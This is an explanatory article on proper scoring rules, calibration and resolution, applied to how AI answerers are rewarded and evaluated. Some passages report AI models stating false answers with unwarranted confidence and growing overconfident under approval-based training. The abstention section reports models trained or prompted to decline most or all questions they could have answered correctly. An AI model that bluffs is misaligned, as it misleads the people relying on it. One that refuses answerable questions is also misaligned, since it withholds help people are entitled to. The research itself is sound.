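# Calibration, sharpness and proper scoring rules as objectives for AI answers

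## How can an answer with a probability be scored so that honesty pays?

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a reported probability and the actual outcome into a number. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), a review of the field, describes how meteorologists devised the first scoring rules to grade rain forecasts and economists later used them to get people to report their beliefs honestly. The same formulas can serve as training rewards for an AI system that answers questions.

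The answerer here is an AI system whose only task is to answer questions. It may also give a probability that its answer is correct, which is called its stated confidence. In the older theory the answerer is a human forecaster, but the mathematics is the same.

Reinforcement learning trains such a system by scoring its outputs with a reward function and adjusting the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Over many rounds, this raises the average reward through whatever behaviour earns it.

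A correctness reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". An approval reward depends on how much a person likes the answer, or how much a model predicts a person would like it. The remaining option is a scoring rule, which bases the reward on the stated confidence, so that a wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores worse than a wrong answer given with 60%. Scoring rules and correctness rewards both need a grader, the person, program or model that decides whether an answer counts as correct.

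Some scoring rules make honesty the best policy. The most obvious one does the opposite.

### Paying for exaggeration

The most natural scoring rule, which gives an AI a score equal to the probability it assigned to whatever proved true, rewards exaggeration. Suppose the AI believes its answer has a 0.7 chance of being correct, where "believes" need only mean that this is the chance given all the information it has. If it reports 0.7, it scores 0.7 when right and 0.3 when wrong, for an average of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If it reports 1, it scores 1 when right and 0 when wrong, for an average of 0.70. The expected score for a report of q is 0.3 + 0.4q, which keeps rising until q = 1.

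Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the same example with three kinds of weather. A forecaster who believes the chances are 70% sun, 20% cloud and 10% rain expects a score of 0.54 from reporting these probabilities honestly and 0.70 from claiming that sun is certain.

Now replace the payment with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. This is a loss, so lower is better. With a belief of 0.7, a report of q has an expected loss of

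0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)².

Suppose an answer has a 0.7 probability of being correct and is scored by squared error. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.21, while reporting 0.5 gives 0.25 and reporting 1 gives 0.30. The expected loss increases by the square of the difference between the reported probability and the true one.

Let S(q, p) be the expected score of a report q when the true probability is p, with higher scores better. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if S(p, p) ≥ S(q, p) for every p and q, so no report has a higher expected score than the true probability. The rule is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when q = p, so every other report has a lower expected score.

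The word "strictly" does real work here. A rule that hands out the same reward whatever happens is proper, and useless. Gneiting and Raftery give a less silly example in the zero-one score, which pays 1 when the option with the highest stated probability comes true. With a belief of 0.7, every report above 0.5 earns the same average of 0.7, so the answerer has no reason to lie and no reason to be precise either. (Terminology varies: Neyman uses "proper" for the strict version.)

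The definition of a proper score assumes that the answerer cares only about its average score, which economists call risk neutrality. *Convexity and incentive design*, a set of lecture notes by Border, makes this assumption explicit. Training that increases average reward satisfies it, at least in theory. Properness also encourages an answerer to report its beliefs honestly but doesn't ensure that those beliefs are accurate. An answerer that assigns a probability of 0.7 to a false claim will report 0.7 and score badly.

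### The Brier, log and spherical rules

Three strictly proper rules come up again and again. For a single answer with stated confidence q:

- **Brier score** (a loss): (1 − q)² if the answer is correct, q² if it is not.
- **Log score:** ln q if the answer is correct, ln(1 − q) if it is not.
- **Spherical score:** q/√(q² + (1 − q)²) if the answer is correct, (1 − q)/√(q² + (1 − q)²) if it is not.

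The spherical formula is easier to understand as a drawing. The report is an arrow with coordinates q and 1 − q, scaled to length 1, and the score is the coordinate for the outcome that occurred. The expected score is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the reported arrow and the arrow of true probabilities, so it is highest when the two point the same way.

Here are the expected values for an answerer whose belief is 0.7:

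| Report | Payment equal to stated probability | Brier loss (lower is better) | Log score | Spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.707 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.762 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.729 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −∞ | 0.700 |

All three proper rules give 0.7 the best score, but they rank the other reports differently. The Brier score rates 0.5 and 0.9 as equally bad, the log score favours the less confident 0.5, and the spherical score favours the more confident 0.9.

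Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, found the same kind of disagreement between scoring rules with bell curves. Outcomes came from a standard normal distribution, and Du compared a forecast that was too wide with one that was too narrow by the same factor. The log score scored the wide forecast better, the continuous ranked probability score (popular in meteorology) scored the narrow one better, and the spherical score scored them equally. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. Every real answerer is imperfect, so whoever picks the rule is also deciding which errors matter most.

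Multiplying a proper score by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change which report has the best expected score. A developer who wants a reward between 0 and 1 can therefore use 1 minus the Brier loss.

### Where proper rules come from

There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and for yes-or-no questions one short construction yields essentially all of them.

Fix a report q and let the true probability p vary. The expected score is

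p·S(q,1) + (1 − p)·S(q,0),

which, plotted against p, is a straight line. Its height is S(q,0) at the left end, where p = 0, and S(q,1) at the right end, where p = 1. Each possible report has a line of its own. An answerer with belief p does best by choosing the report whose line is highest above p, and under a proper rule that is the line for q = p.

Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest answerer with belief p. Then G traces the upper edge of the whole family of lines. The upper edge of a family of straight lines is always convex, which means that it bends upwards like a bowl, or at least never bends downwards. The line for report q touches this edge at q and never rises above it, so it is the tangent to G at q. The height of that tangent above p is G(q) + (p − q)G′(q), where G′ is the slope of G. Setting p to 1 and then to 0 gives the scoring rule itself:

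S(q,1) = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q)

S(q,0) = G(q) − qG′(q)

Conversely, these two formulas turn any convex G into a proper rule, and the rule is strictly proper if G is strictly convex, with no straight stretches. An answerer who believes p and reports it gets an expected score equal to the height of the curve at p. Reporting q instead gives the height, also at p, of the tangent drawn at q. A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so a dishonest report can't raise the expected score, and if G is strictly convex it always lowers it. The vertical gap between the curve and the tangent, called the Bregman divergence, is the expected score lost by reporting q.

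To recover the Brier score, take G(q) = q² − q, whose slope is 2q − 1. Then

S(q,1) = q² − q + (1 − q)(2q − 1) = −(1 − q)²

S(q,0) = q² − q − q(2q − 1) = −q²

which is the Brier loss with its sign flipped, so that higher is better. The numbers from the worked case reappear as heights. Above p = 0.7 the curve stands at −0.21. The tangent drawn at 0.5 is flat and passes at −0.25, and the tangent drawn at 1 passes at −0.30.

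The log score comes from G(q) = q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q), the negative of Shannon's entropy, and the expected score lost by misreporting is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the spherical score, G is the length of the vector (q, 1 − q), which is √(q² + (1 − q)²). For the zero-one score, G is the larger of q and 1 − q, so its graph is two straight segments that meet at one half. A dishonest report therefore gets the same expected score as an honest one if both are on the same side of one half.

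The picture also shows why scoring an answer by the probability it gave to the actual outcome fails. An honest answerer who believes q expects q² + (1 − q)², a convex curve with slope 4q − 2. The line for report q should touch this curve at q, but its slope is 2q − 1, only half as steep. Except at q = 0.5, it therefore crosses the curve and runs above it just to one side of q. An answerer whose belief lies there expects a higher score from reporting q than from reporting honestly.

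The curvature of G at a given probability determines the expected penalty for a small misreport there. For the Brier score the curvature is the same everywhere, so a misreport of 0.01 adds a penalty of 0.0001 whether the true probability is 0.5 or 0.98. For the log score the curvature is 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 4 at 0.5 and about 101 at 0.99. Gneiting and Raftery, following Mark Schervish's 1989 work, connect this to decisions. A person who acts on a probability has some threshold for acting, which depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes is, and a proper rule amounts to a weighted average of losses over all such thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score gives much more weight to those near 0 and 1.

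### The log score against the Brier score

The most obvious difference is that the Brier loss cannot exceed 1, while the log score can fall without limit. Suppose an answerer gives probability 0.01 to something that proves true. Its Brier loss is 0.98 and its log score is −4.6. If it had stated 0.0001 instead, the Brier loss would rise only slightly, to 0.9998, while the log score would fall to −9.2. At a stated probability of 0, the Brier loss is 1 and the log score is minus infinity, so the answerer's total log score stays at minus infinity however good its other answers are.

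Neyman recommends the log score when the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters, because it gives forecasters a reason to think hard before assigning an outcome a probability near zero. However, a few confident mistakes can dominate an average log score.

The other difference appears only with three or more options. The log score is local, meaning it depends only on the probability given to the true option. Border and Neyman both note that, with three or more outcomes, it is the only strictly proper rule with this property, up to rescaling. The Brier score adds up the squared errors over all the options, so it also depends on how the answerer divides the remaining probability among the wrong ones.

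Suppose a question has three possible answers, and the first is right. Answerer A gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0, while answerer B gives 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. A put more probability on the right answer, so it has the better log score. But A has the worse Brier loss, 0.50 against about 0.41, because it put so much probability on a single wrong answer.

Du considers such verdicts bad advice and wants every evaluation to use the log score. The statistician José Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability near the true value should count when judging a scientist's conclusions. Atmospheric scientists have understandably resisted, because for a quantity like temperature, a forecast that narrowly misses deserves more credit than one that misses by twenty degrees. A local rule can't give that credit, since it counts only the probability near the true value. This disagreement doesn't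 arise for a single stated confidence. With only two outcomes, the probability of one fixes the probability of the other, so every rule is local, and the remaining choice is between a bounded and an unbounded penalty.

### Calibration, sharpness and the base rate

An answerer is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often its claims are true. For example, 70% of the claims it gives a probability of 70% should be true. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 rain forecasts that were poorly calibrated. When forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time.

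Sharpness is how close the stated probabilities are to 0 or 1. It doesn't depend on the outcomes, so an answerer can be sharp and wrong. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024) describes a consensus among forecasters that forecasts should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. A proper score responds to both sharpness and calibration. Its average splits into separate terms for calibration and for resolution, which is how much the true frequencies differ between groups of questions that received different probabilities.

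The base rate is the fraction of answers to a set of questions that are true. A forecaster with no skill should report this rate, whose weather equivalent meteorologists call climatology.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between stated confidence and the observed frequency of correct answers. Researchers usually compute it by grouping answers of similar confidence into bins and weighting each bin's gap by the number of answers in it. If an answerer gives 90% confidence to ten answers and gets seven right, then gives 60% to ten others and gets six right, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, and the ECE is 0.1.

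A raw score also depends on how hard the questions were. Border gives the example of the television weatherman in the film *L.A. Story*, who forecasts accurately days ahead because the weather in Los Angeles is always perfect. Meteorologists correct for this with skill scores, which measure how much a forecaster improves on a reference such as the base rate. But Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier score, the gain from gaming them shrinks toward zero as the number of independent forecasts grows.

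### From rain forecasts to a general theory

Weather forecasters gave numerical probabilities before there was a sound way to score them. W. E. Cooke began issuing rough ones in Western Australia in 1905. An American official, E. B. Garriott, objected that the public wanted its forecasts "concisely and in unequivocal terms".

Brier, who worked at the U.S. Weather Bureau, complained that forecasters hedged because they could often predict a forecast's effect on their grade more easily than they could predict the weather. He wanted a score that could not push them into saying something they did not think. His version summed the squared errors over both rain and no rain, so it ran from 0 (best) to 2, twice the scale now common for yes-or-no questions. In his example of ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions, the forecasters scored 0.19. Stating the base rate of 0.3 every time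 would have scored 0.42. He warned forecasters tempted to state only zeros and ones that they would fool only themselves. He attributed some of the early complaints about the score to forecasters' disillusionment at finding out how rarely they could predict rain with confidence.

Border finds Brier's argument that honesty is optimal hard to follow. I. J. Good proposed the log score in 1952 and suggested that the Met Office's funding should vary with it. In 1956 John McCarthy stated the link between proper rules and convex functions without proving it. Arlo Hendrickson and Robert Buehler published a full proof in 1971. The same year Leonard Savage built a theory of how to elicit personal probabilities around the convex form, which is now named after him. The word "proper" seems to date from a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy.

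In the 1960s and 1970s, scores were mainly used to reward people. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) describes them as reward systems that induced human experts to express their judgements as probabilities. Some forecasting sites still use scores this way. Good Judgment Open scores its members with the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the log score.

Gneiting and Raftery's 2007 paper extended the convex characterisation from short lists of outcomes to general probability distributions. It also set out a second use for strictly proper rules, which is to fit a statistical model by adjusting its parameters to maximise its average score on the data. With the log score, this is maximum likelihood, the most widely used method in statistics for fitting a probability model.

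## What do accuracy and approval reward in an answerer?

A correctness reward makes guessing the best policy on every question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none, a best guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Even a birthday picked blindly has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) proves that this holds in general, because whatever the answerer believes, some answer has a positive chance of earning the point.

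A reward for correctness alone favours knowledge, since the best guess is the most probable answer, but it ignores stated confidence. In practice confidence drifts up, though the reward gives no obvious reason for it to rise rather than fall. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that language models trained on correctness alone were more overconfident than those trained on any other reward it compared, while two rewards based on the Brier score produced well-calibrated models. Other models and datasets showed similar trends, apart from one small model that often broke the required answer format.

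### False statements from error-free text

Language models start producing falsehoods before anyone rewards them for answers. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that even when the text contains no errors, pretraining creates pressure towards hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods stated with confidence.

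If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, a model can learn that a date follows "was born on" but has no basis for favouring one date over another. Its best prediction spreads the probability evenly over 365 dates, and the log score used in pretraining rewards this spread. When the model then has to write down a date, it states one without showing the uncertainty that its probabilities correctly reflected, and it is wrong 364 times out of 365.

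The general proof turns writing into a yes-or-no problem. Build a test set in which half the texts are valid and half are random errors, and use the model as a classifier that labels a text valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when classifying) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts. For birthdays their ratio is tiny, because each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts it labels valid and those texts' share of real text. This gap is a weak form of miscalibration. Pretraining pushes it towards zero, because a model with a large gap could improve its log score just by rescaling its probabilities. So a model has to write false statements where it can't tell them from true ones.

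How often this happens depends on how many facts the training text mentions only once. Alan Turing found that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. Kalai and colleagues use this to show that, for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. Training text mentions national capitals many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

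The theory doesn't explain why models have often invented book and article references, since real ones usually appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to networks being worse than databases at storing titles. The proof also doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable in a finished product. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list, does arithmetic and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

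### How benchmarks grade "I don't know"

Later training reduces hallucination but has not eliminated it. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to judge their models. They examined ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine grade each response as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply containing hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so a made-up answer may still score higher than "I don't know".

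A benchmark score isn't itself a training reward, but the argument is that developers use these scores to choose data, methods and finished models, and so still favor models that guess. That is plausible, though the grading survey doesn't measure how much hallucination this incentive causes.

### Stating the price of an error

The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. An answerer with confidence p expects

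p − (1 − p)L,

which is positive only when p > L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve, which gives

L = t/(1 − t).

For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). An answerer with 80% confidence then expects to score 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 by answering and should answer, while one with 70% confidence expects 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 and should decline. A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, and one of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9. Giving t points for "I don't know" and zero for an error creates the same incentives. Each penalty tests confidence at a single threshold, whereas a proper scoring rule averages over many.

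Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in India's engineering entrance exam and formerly in the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the penalty should be stated in the question, and that mainstream benchmarks should adopt this approach, since developers give little attention to separate hallucination tests. If the penalty is not stated, a model that often declines to answer does best under a harsh penalty, and one that rarely declines does best under a mild one. If it is stated, the same model can adjust and do well under both.

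Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the proposal on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They tested four leading models with a simple method for reducing hallucination, in which the model answers twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it says "I don't know". The table shows average scores without and with this check.

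| Model | Accuracy, no scoring stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | No penalty, stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

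The check lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated the scoring, the check improved every model's score. The small gains in the no-penalty column come from a different procedure, in which the model had to answer every question, so the second step picked the better of two answers instead of declining. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the check scored below zero and would have done better by never answering.

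Accuracy doesn't distinguish wrong answers from declined ones, and this affects how two smaller OpenAI models rank. With no scoring stated, o4-mini ranked first on accuracy, with 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. When the questions included a statement that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini stopped declining and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini, so its lower accuracy before had come from declining to answer.

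### Approval and confident wording

When the reward is approval, "I don't know" has no fixed score. A person may well prefer an honest admission to a bluff, so what a model learns from this reward depends on what people like and how well a program predicts it. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to raise the predicted score. RLHF has reduced some errors, such as repeating conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

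Reinforcement learning seems to worsen calibration. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 included a chart, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, of the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The chart is based on the probabilities the model assigned to the options A to D, which can differ from the confidence it states in words.

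Leng and colleagues found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) that RLHF tends to make models express too much confidence in their answers, and traced this to reward models that favoured high confidence scores whatever the quality of the answer. Two methods each reduced calibration error while keeping performance comparable to standard training. One included confidence scores in the reward model's training, and the other adjusted each reward by comparing it with a running average of past rewards. At least part of the overconfidence therefore comes from how developers build the reward model, and they can fix that part while still training for approval.

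It is less clear whether the bias begins with the human raters. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical essay, argues that it does, because people comparing two answers mark down the one that admits uncertainty or offers little information. That would explain the reward models' behaviour, but the essay doesn't measure whether raters do this. Reward models also learn preferences unrelated to confidence. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), even the best of them are sensitive to writing style, so a language model can earn a higher score just for phrasing that resembles what the reward model was built on.

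### Do other scoring schemes change the rankings?

Some scoring schemes change how models rank, while others make little difference. In *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), Balepur and colleagues gave 31 language models multiple-choice questions under six schemes borrowed from education and compared the rankings with those from plain accuracy. Negative marking, which lets a model decline to answer and deducts points for errors, barely changed the order. Its penalty is mild. On a question with four options, an error loses a third of a point, which is just enough that blind guessing gains nothing on average. By the formula above, answering raises the expected score at any confidence over 25%, so a model that can rule out one option should still guess.

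A scheme with three confidence levels also changed the models' order little, even though a wrong answer at the highest level loses 6 points and that level is worth choosing only above 80% confidence. The order changed more when models gave a probability for every option, scored by the Brier score, when they eliminated wrong options, or when they could keep trying until they were right. The last scheme often predicted the rankings on LLM Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers, better than accuracy did. Users may therefore value a model that recovers well from a mistake, which neither accuracy nor a penalty for errors measures.

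Open-ended factual questions leave more room for bluffing than multiple-choice ones. *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025), scores models on how far their right answers outnumber their wrong ones. At its launch in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0, so they were right barely more often than wrong. Grok 4 was the most accurate, but Anthropic's models led the overall index because they hallucinated less.

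About a year later, the top scores were 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 was again the most accurate, with 68% right, so it was wrong on roughly 22% of the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon was outside the top three for accuracy, and the third-place entry got 66% right, so Gemini was wrong on at most about 12%. The penalty for wrong answers still changes which model comes first, but models now get far more questions right and guess less than in 2025.

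### Too much abstention

Penalties can also make an answerer useless. In an earlier edition of the Artificial Analysis ranking, the model with the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, had only about a billion parameters. A model can get a rate that low by declining to answer almost every question.

Training can produce the same result. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained a two-billion-parameter model on medical entrance exam questions, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". The share of right answers fell from 46.8% to 15%, and the model declined 78% of the questions. When the reward for "I don't know" was 0.3, it declined all of them. The test set had only about 100 questions, but the direction of the effect is clear.

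Measured by its own reward, though, the first of these runs succeeded. Wrong answers fell from 53.2% to 6%, so the average score rose from about −0.06 to 0.09. Under these rewards, answering is worthwhile only above 50% confidence, and the original model was right less than half the time. Unless it could tell which of its answers were right, the sensible policy was to decline nearly every question. A larger model, with four billion parameters, did better. Even when "I don't know" earned 0.3, it answered 48% of questions correctly, down from 67.5%, while its errors fell from 32.5% to 10.3%.

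Vague instructions can cause the same trouble without any training. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models to say "I don't know" when uncertain, then made them guess on every question they had declined. GPT-5 mini answered only 29% of the questions and withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%. In a fuller prompt, the researchers asked for a confidence level, urged honesty and offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for declining. GPT-5 mini then answered 56% of the questions and withheld only about a fifth of its right answers. Under this scoring, answering is worthwhile above 70% confidence, but only 64.5% of the answers it gave were right, so it still answered too often.

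Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely say what confidence threshold they want. A person who could have used an answer with a 60% chance of being right gets nothing from an answerer that declines whenever it is less than 75% confident.

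## Why is calibration alone not enough?

An answerer that states probabilities never has to decline a question, but it can be as useless as one that always declines. Suppose half of a set of claims are true and the answerer gives every claim a probability of 50%. It is perfectly calibrated, because calibration only requires the stated probabilities to match how often the claims are true, but nobody can use its answers to tell a true claim from a false one. A little algebra splits the answerer's score into one part that measures calibration and another that reflects what it knows.

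### Splitting the Brier score

Sort the claims into groups by the probability the answerer gave them. In one group the answerer stated P, and a fraction f of the claims proved true. A true claim costs (1 − P)² and a false one costs P², so the average loss in the group is

f(1 − P)² + (1 − f)P² = (f − P)² + f(1 − f).

The first term is the squared gap between the stated probability P and the frequency. The second is the loss that remains when P equals the frequency. It is small if nearly all the claims in the group are true, or nearly all are false.

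Now let b be the base rate over all the claims. If each group counts in proportion to its size, the average of f is b, and so the average of f(1 − f) equals b(1 − b) minus the average of (f − b)². Altogether,

Brier loss = average of (f − P)² − average of (f − b)² + b(1 − b).

Allan Murphy published this three-part split in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). The first term is the calibration error, which meteorologists call reliability, although a lower value is better. The second is resolution, which lowers the loss. The third is uncertainty, which depends on the claims, not the answerer.

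Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gets the same terms by comparing three sets of forecasts: the original forecasts, a corrected set in which each P is replaced by the f of its group, and a set that gives the base rate every time. Calibration error is how much the correction reduces the loss. Resolution is how much lower the corrected forecasts' loss is than the base-rate forecasts' loss, and uncertainty is the loss of the base-rate forecasts.

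Here are five answerers on 100 claims, 50 of them true. All but the first divide the claims into two groups of 50.

| Stated probabilities | Share true in each group | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for everything | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 90% and 10% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 90% and 10% | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
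| 0.1 and 0.9 | 90% and 10% | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 100% and 0% | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |

The first two answerers are both perfectly calibrated, but only the second is useful. The third is overconfident, which adds 0.01 to its loss. The fourth has its labels backwards, which ruins its score, but its resolution matches the second's because it sorted the claims equally well. The last is badly calibrated but has the lowest loss of the five because it separated every true claim from every false one. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, use the same 75% and 25% for a forecaster who sorts rainy days from dry ones perfectly but mislabels them. They describe forecasting as two jobs, sorting days into bins and labeling each bin.

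Bad labels are much easier to fix than bad sorting. Anyone with a record of the fourth answerer's results can turn it into the second by swapping its labels. Relabelling can't help the first, because it has only one bin. Zhu and Ebert likewise say that a statistical correction can always repair a weather model's reliability but cannot improve its resolution.

The correction can also be made as each forecast arrives, before the outcome is known. Foster and Hart replace the forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that received the same forecast. In the long run, this lowers the Brier loss by the original forecaster's whole calibration error, whatever the weather does. They call this "calibeating".

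### The same split for other scores

Nothing in the argument depends on squared error. Recall the curve G, whose height at p is the expected score of an honest answerer with belief p. In a group where a fraction f of the claims are true, an answerer who stated P gets an average score equal to the height, at f, of the tangent drawn at P. That is G(f) minus the gap between curve and tangent. Averaging over the groups gives

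average score = G(b) + (average of G(f) − G(b)) − average gap.

Higher scores are better here, so the signs are the reverse of Murphy's. G(b) is the score for always stating the base rate, the bracket is resolution, and the gap is calibration error. Resolution is never negative, because G is convex and the average of f is b. DeGroot and Fienberg derived a similar decomposition for yes-or-no events in the early 1980s, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* extended it to events with any finite number of outcomes.

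With the log score, the terms measure information, in bits if the logarithms are base 2. Uncertainty is the entropy of the base rate, which is 1 bit per claim when half the claims are true. Resolution is the mutual information between the stated probability and the truth, meaning the average number of bits a user learns about a claim from seeing the stated probability. The answerer that states 0.9 and 0.1 has a resolution of 0.53 bits, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The answerer that states 1 and 0 has the same resolution, but its calibration error is infinite because it assigned zero probability to outcomes that occurred.

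### When is one calibrated answerer better than another?

Two calibrated answerers differ only in how well they separate true claims from false ones. DeGroot and Fienberg showed that one is at least as good as the other under every proper scoring rule if it could imitate the other by adding noise to its own reports. They call such an answerer "at least as refined". For example, the answerer that states 0.9 and 0.1 could replace each 0.9 with 0.7 three-quarters of the time and with 0.3 otherwise, and each 0.1 with 0.3 three-quarters of the time and with 0.7 otherwise. The result is a calibrated answerer that states 0.7 and 0.3. Noise can't add information, so the original reports must be at least as informative as the noisy ones.

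For many pairs of answerers, this condition holds in neither direction. For example, an answerer might be certain about 60 of the 100 claims, and right about all of them, but state 0.5 for the other 40. It is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier loss is 0.10, slightly worse than the 0.09 of the answerer that states 0.9 and 0.1, but its average log score (in natural logarithms) is −0.28, better than the other's −0.33. Which answerer ranks higher therefore depends on the scoring rule.

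Calibration itself doesn't depend on the rule in this way. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) prove that if the calibration error shrinks to zero under the Brier score, it does so under every bounded proper score. Their theorem doesn't cover the log score, which is unbounded. Comparisons between sorters, however, can depend on the rule. Foster and Hart construct two perfectly calibrated sequences of forecasts where one matches or beats the other under the Brier score but loses under the spherical score.

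### Sharpness and resolution

Unlike resolution, sharpness is something a user can measure before knowing any outcomes. Syrjänen (2025), in *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models*, proposes a scale from 0 for an even spread over the options to 1 for certainty. For a single claim with stated probability q, sharpness is |2q − 1|, so 0.9 and 0.1 both score 0.8. The answerer with its labels backwards is therefore as sharp as the one with its labels right, and the answerer that states 1 and 0 is sharper than both without having any more information.

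Among calibrated answerers judging the same claims, the sharper one always has the higher resolution, if sharpness is measured by the average of P(1 − P). This average falls as the stated probabilities move towards 0 and 1, so a lower average means sharper answers. When every P equals its f, the average equals uncertainty minus resolution. Uncertainty depends only on the claims, so a calibrated answerer with a lower average must have higher resolution.

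Comparing calibrated answerers by sharpness is not valid when they are tested on different sets of claims. If 95% of the claims in a set are true, an answerer that always states 0.95 is calibrated and very sharp, but its resolution is zero.

### Does the sharpest calibrated forecaster know the truth?

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed that forecasters should maximise sharpness subject to calibration, a principle most forecasters now accept. They had in mind forecasts of quantities such as wind speed, where the forecast is a curve of probabilities. The usual calibration check for such forecasts finds the percentile of the forecast at which each outcome fell. Over many forecasts, these percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100.

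They showed by simulation how easy this check is to pass. Each day, the simulation draws a number μ, which stands for the state of the atmosphere, from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. It then draws the outcome from a bell curve centred on μ, also with variance 1. The ideal forecaster sees μ and states the right curve. The base-rate forecaster ignores μ and always states the long-run spread of outcomes. An "unfocused" forecaster sees μ but blends the right curve with one shifted up or down at random. The last forecaster, which they took from a 2001 paper by Thomas Hamill, assigns each day's forecast to one of three students. One student aims too high, another aims too low, and the third states too wide a range.

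| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% range | Average width of that range | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | −1.41 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | −1.52 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | −1.53 |
| Base rate | 90.7% | 4.65 | −1.75 |

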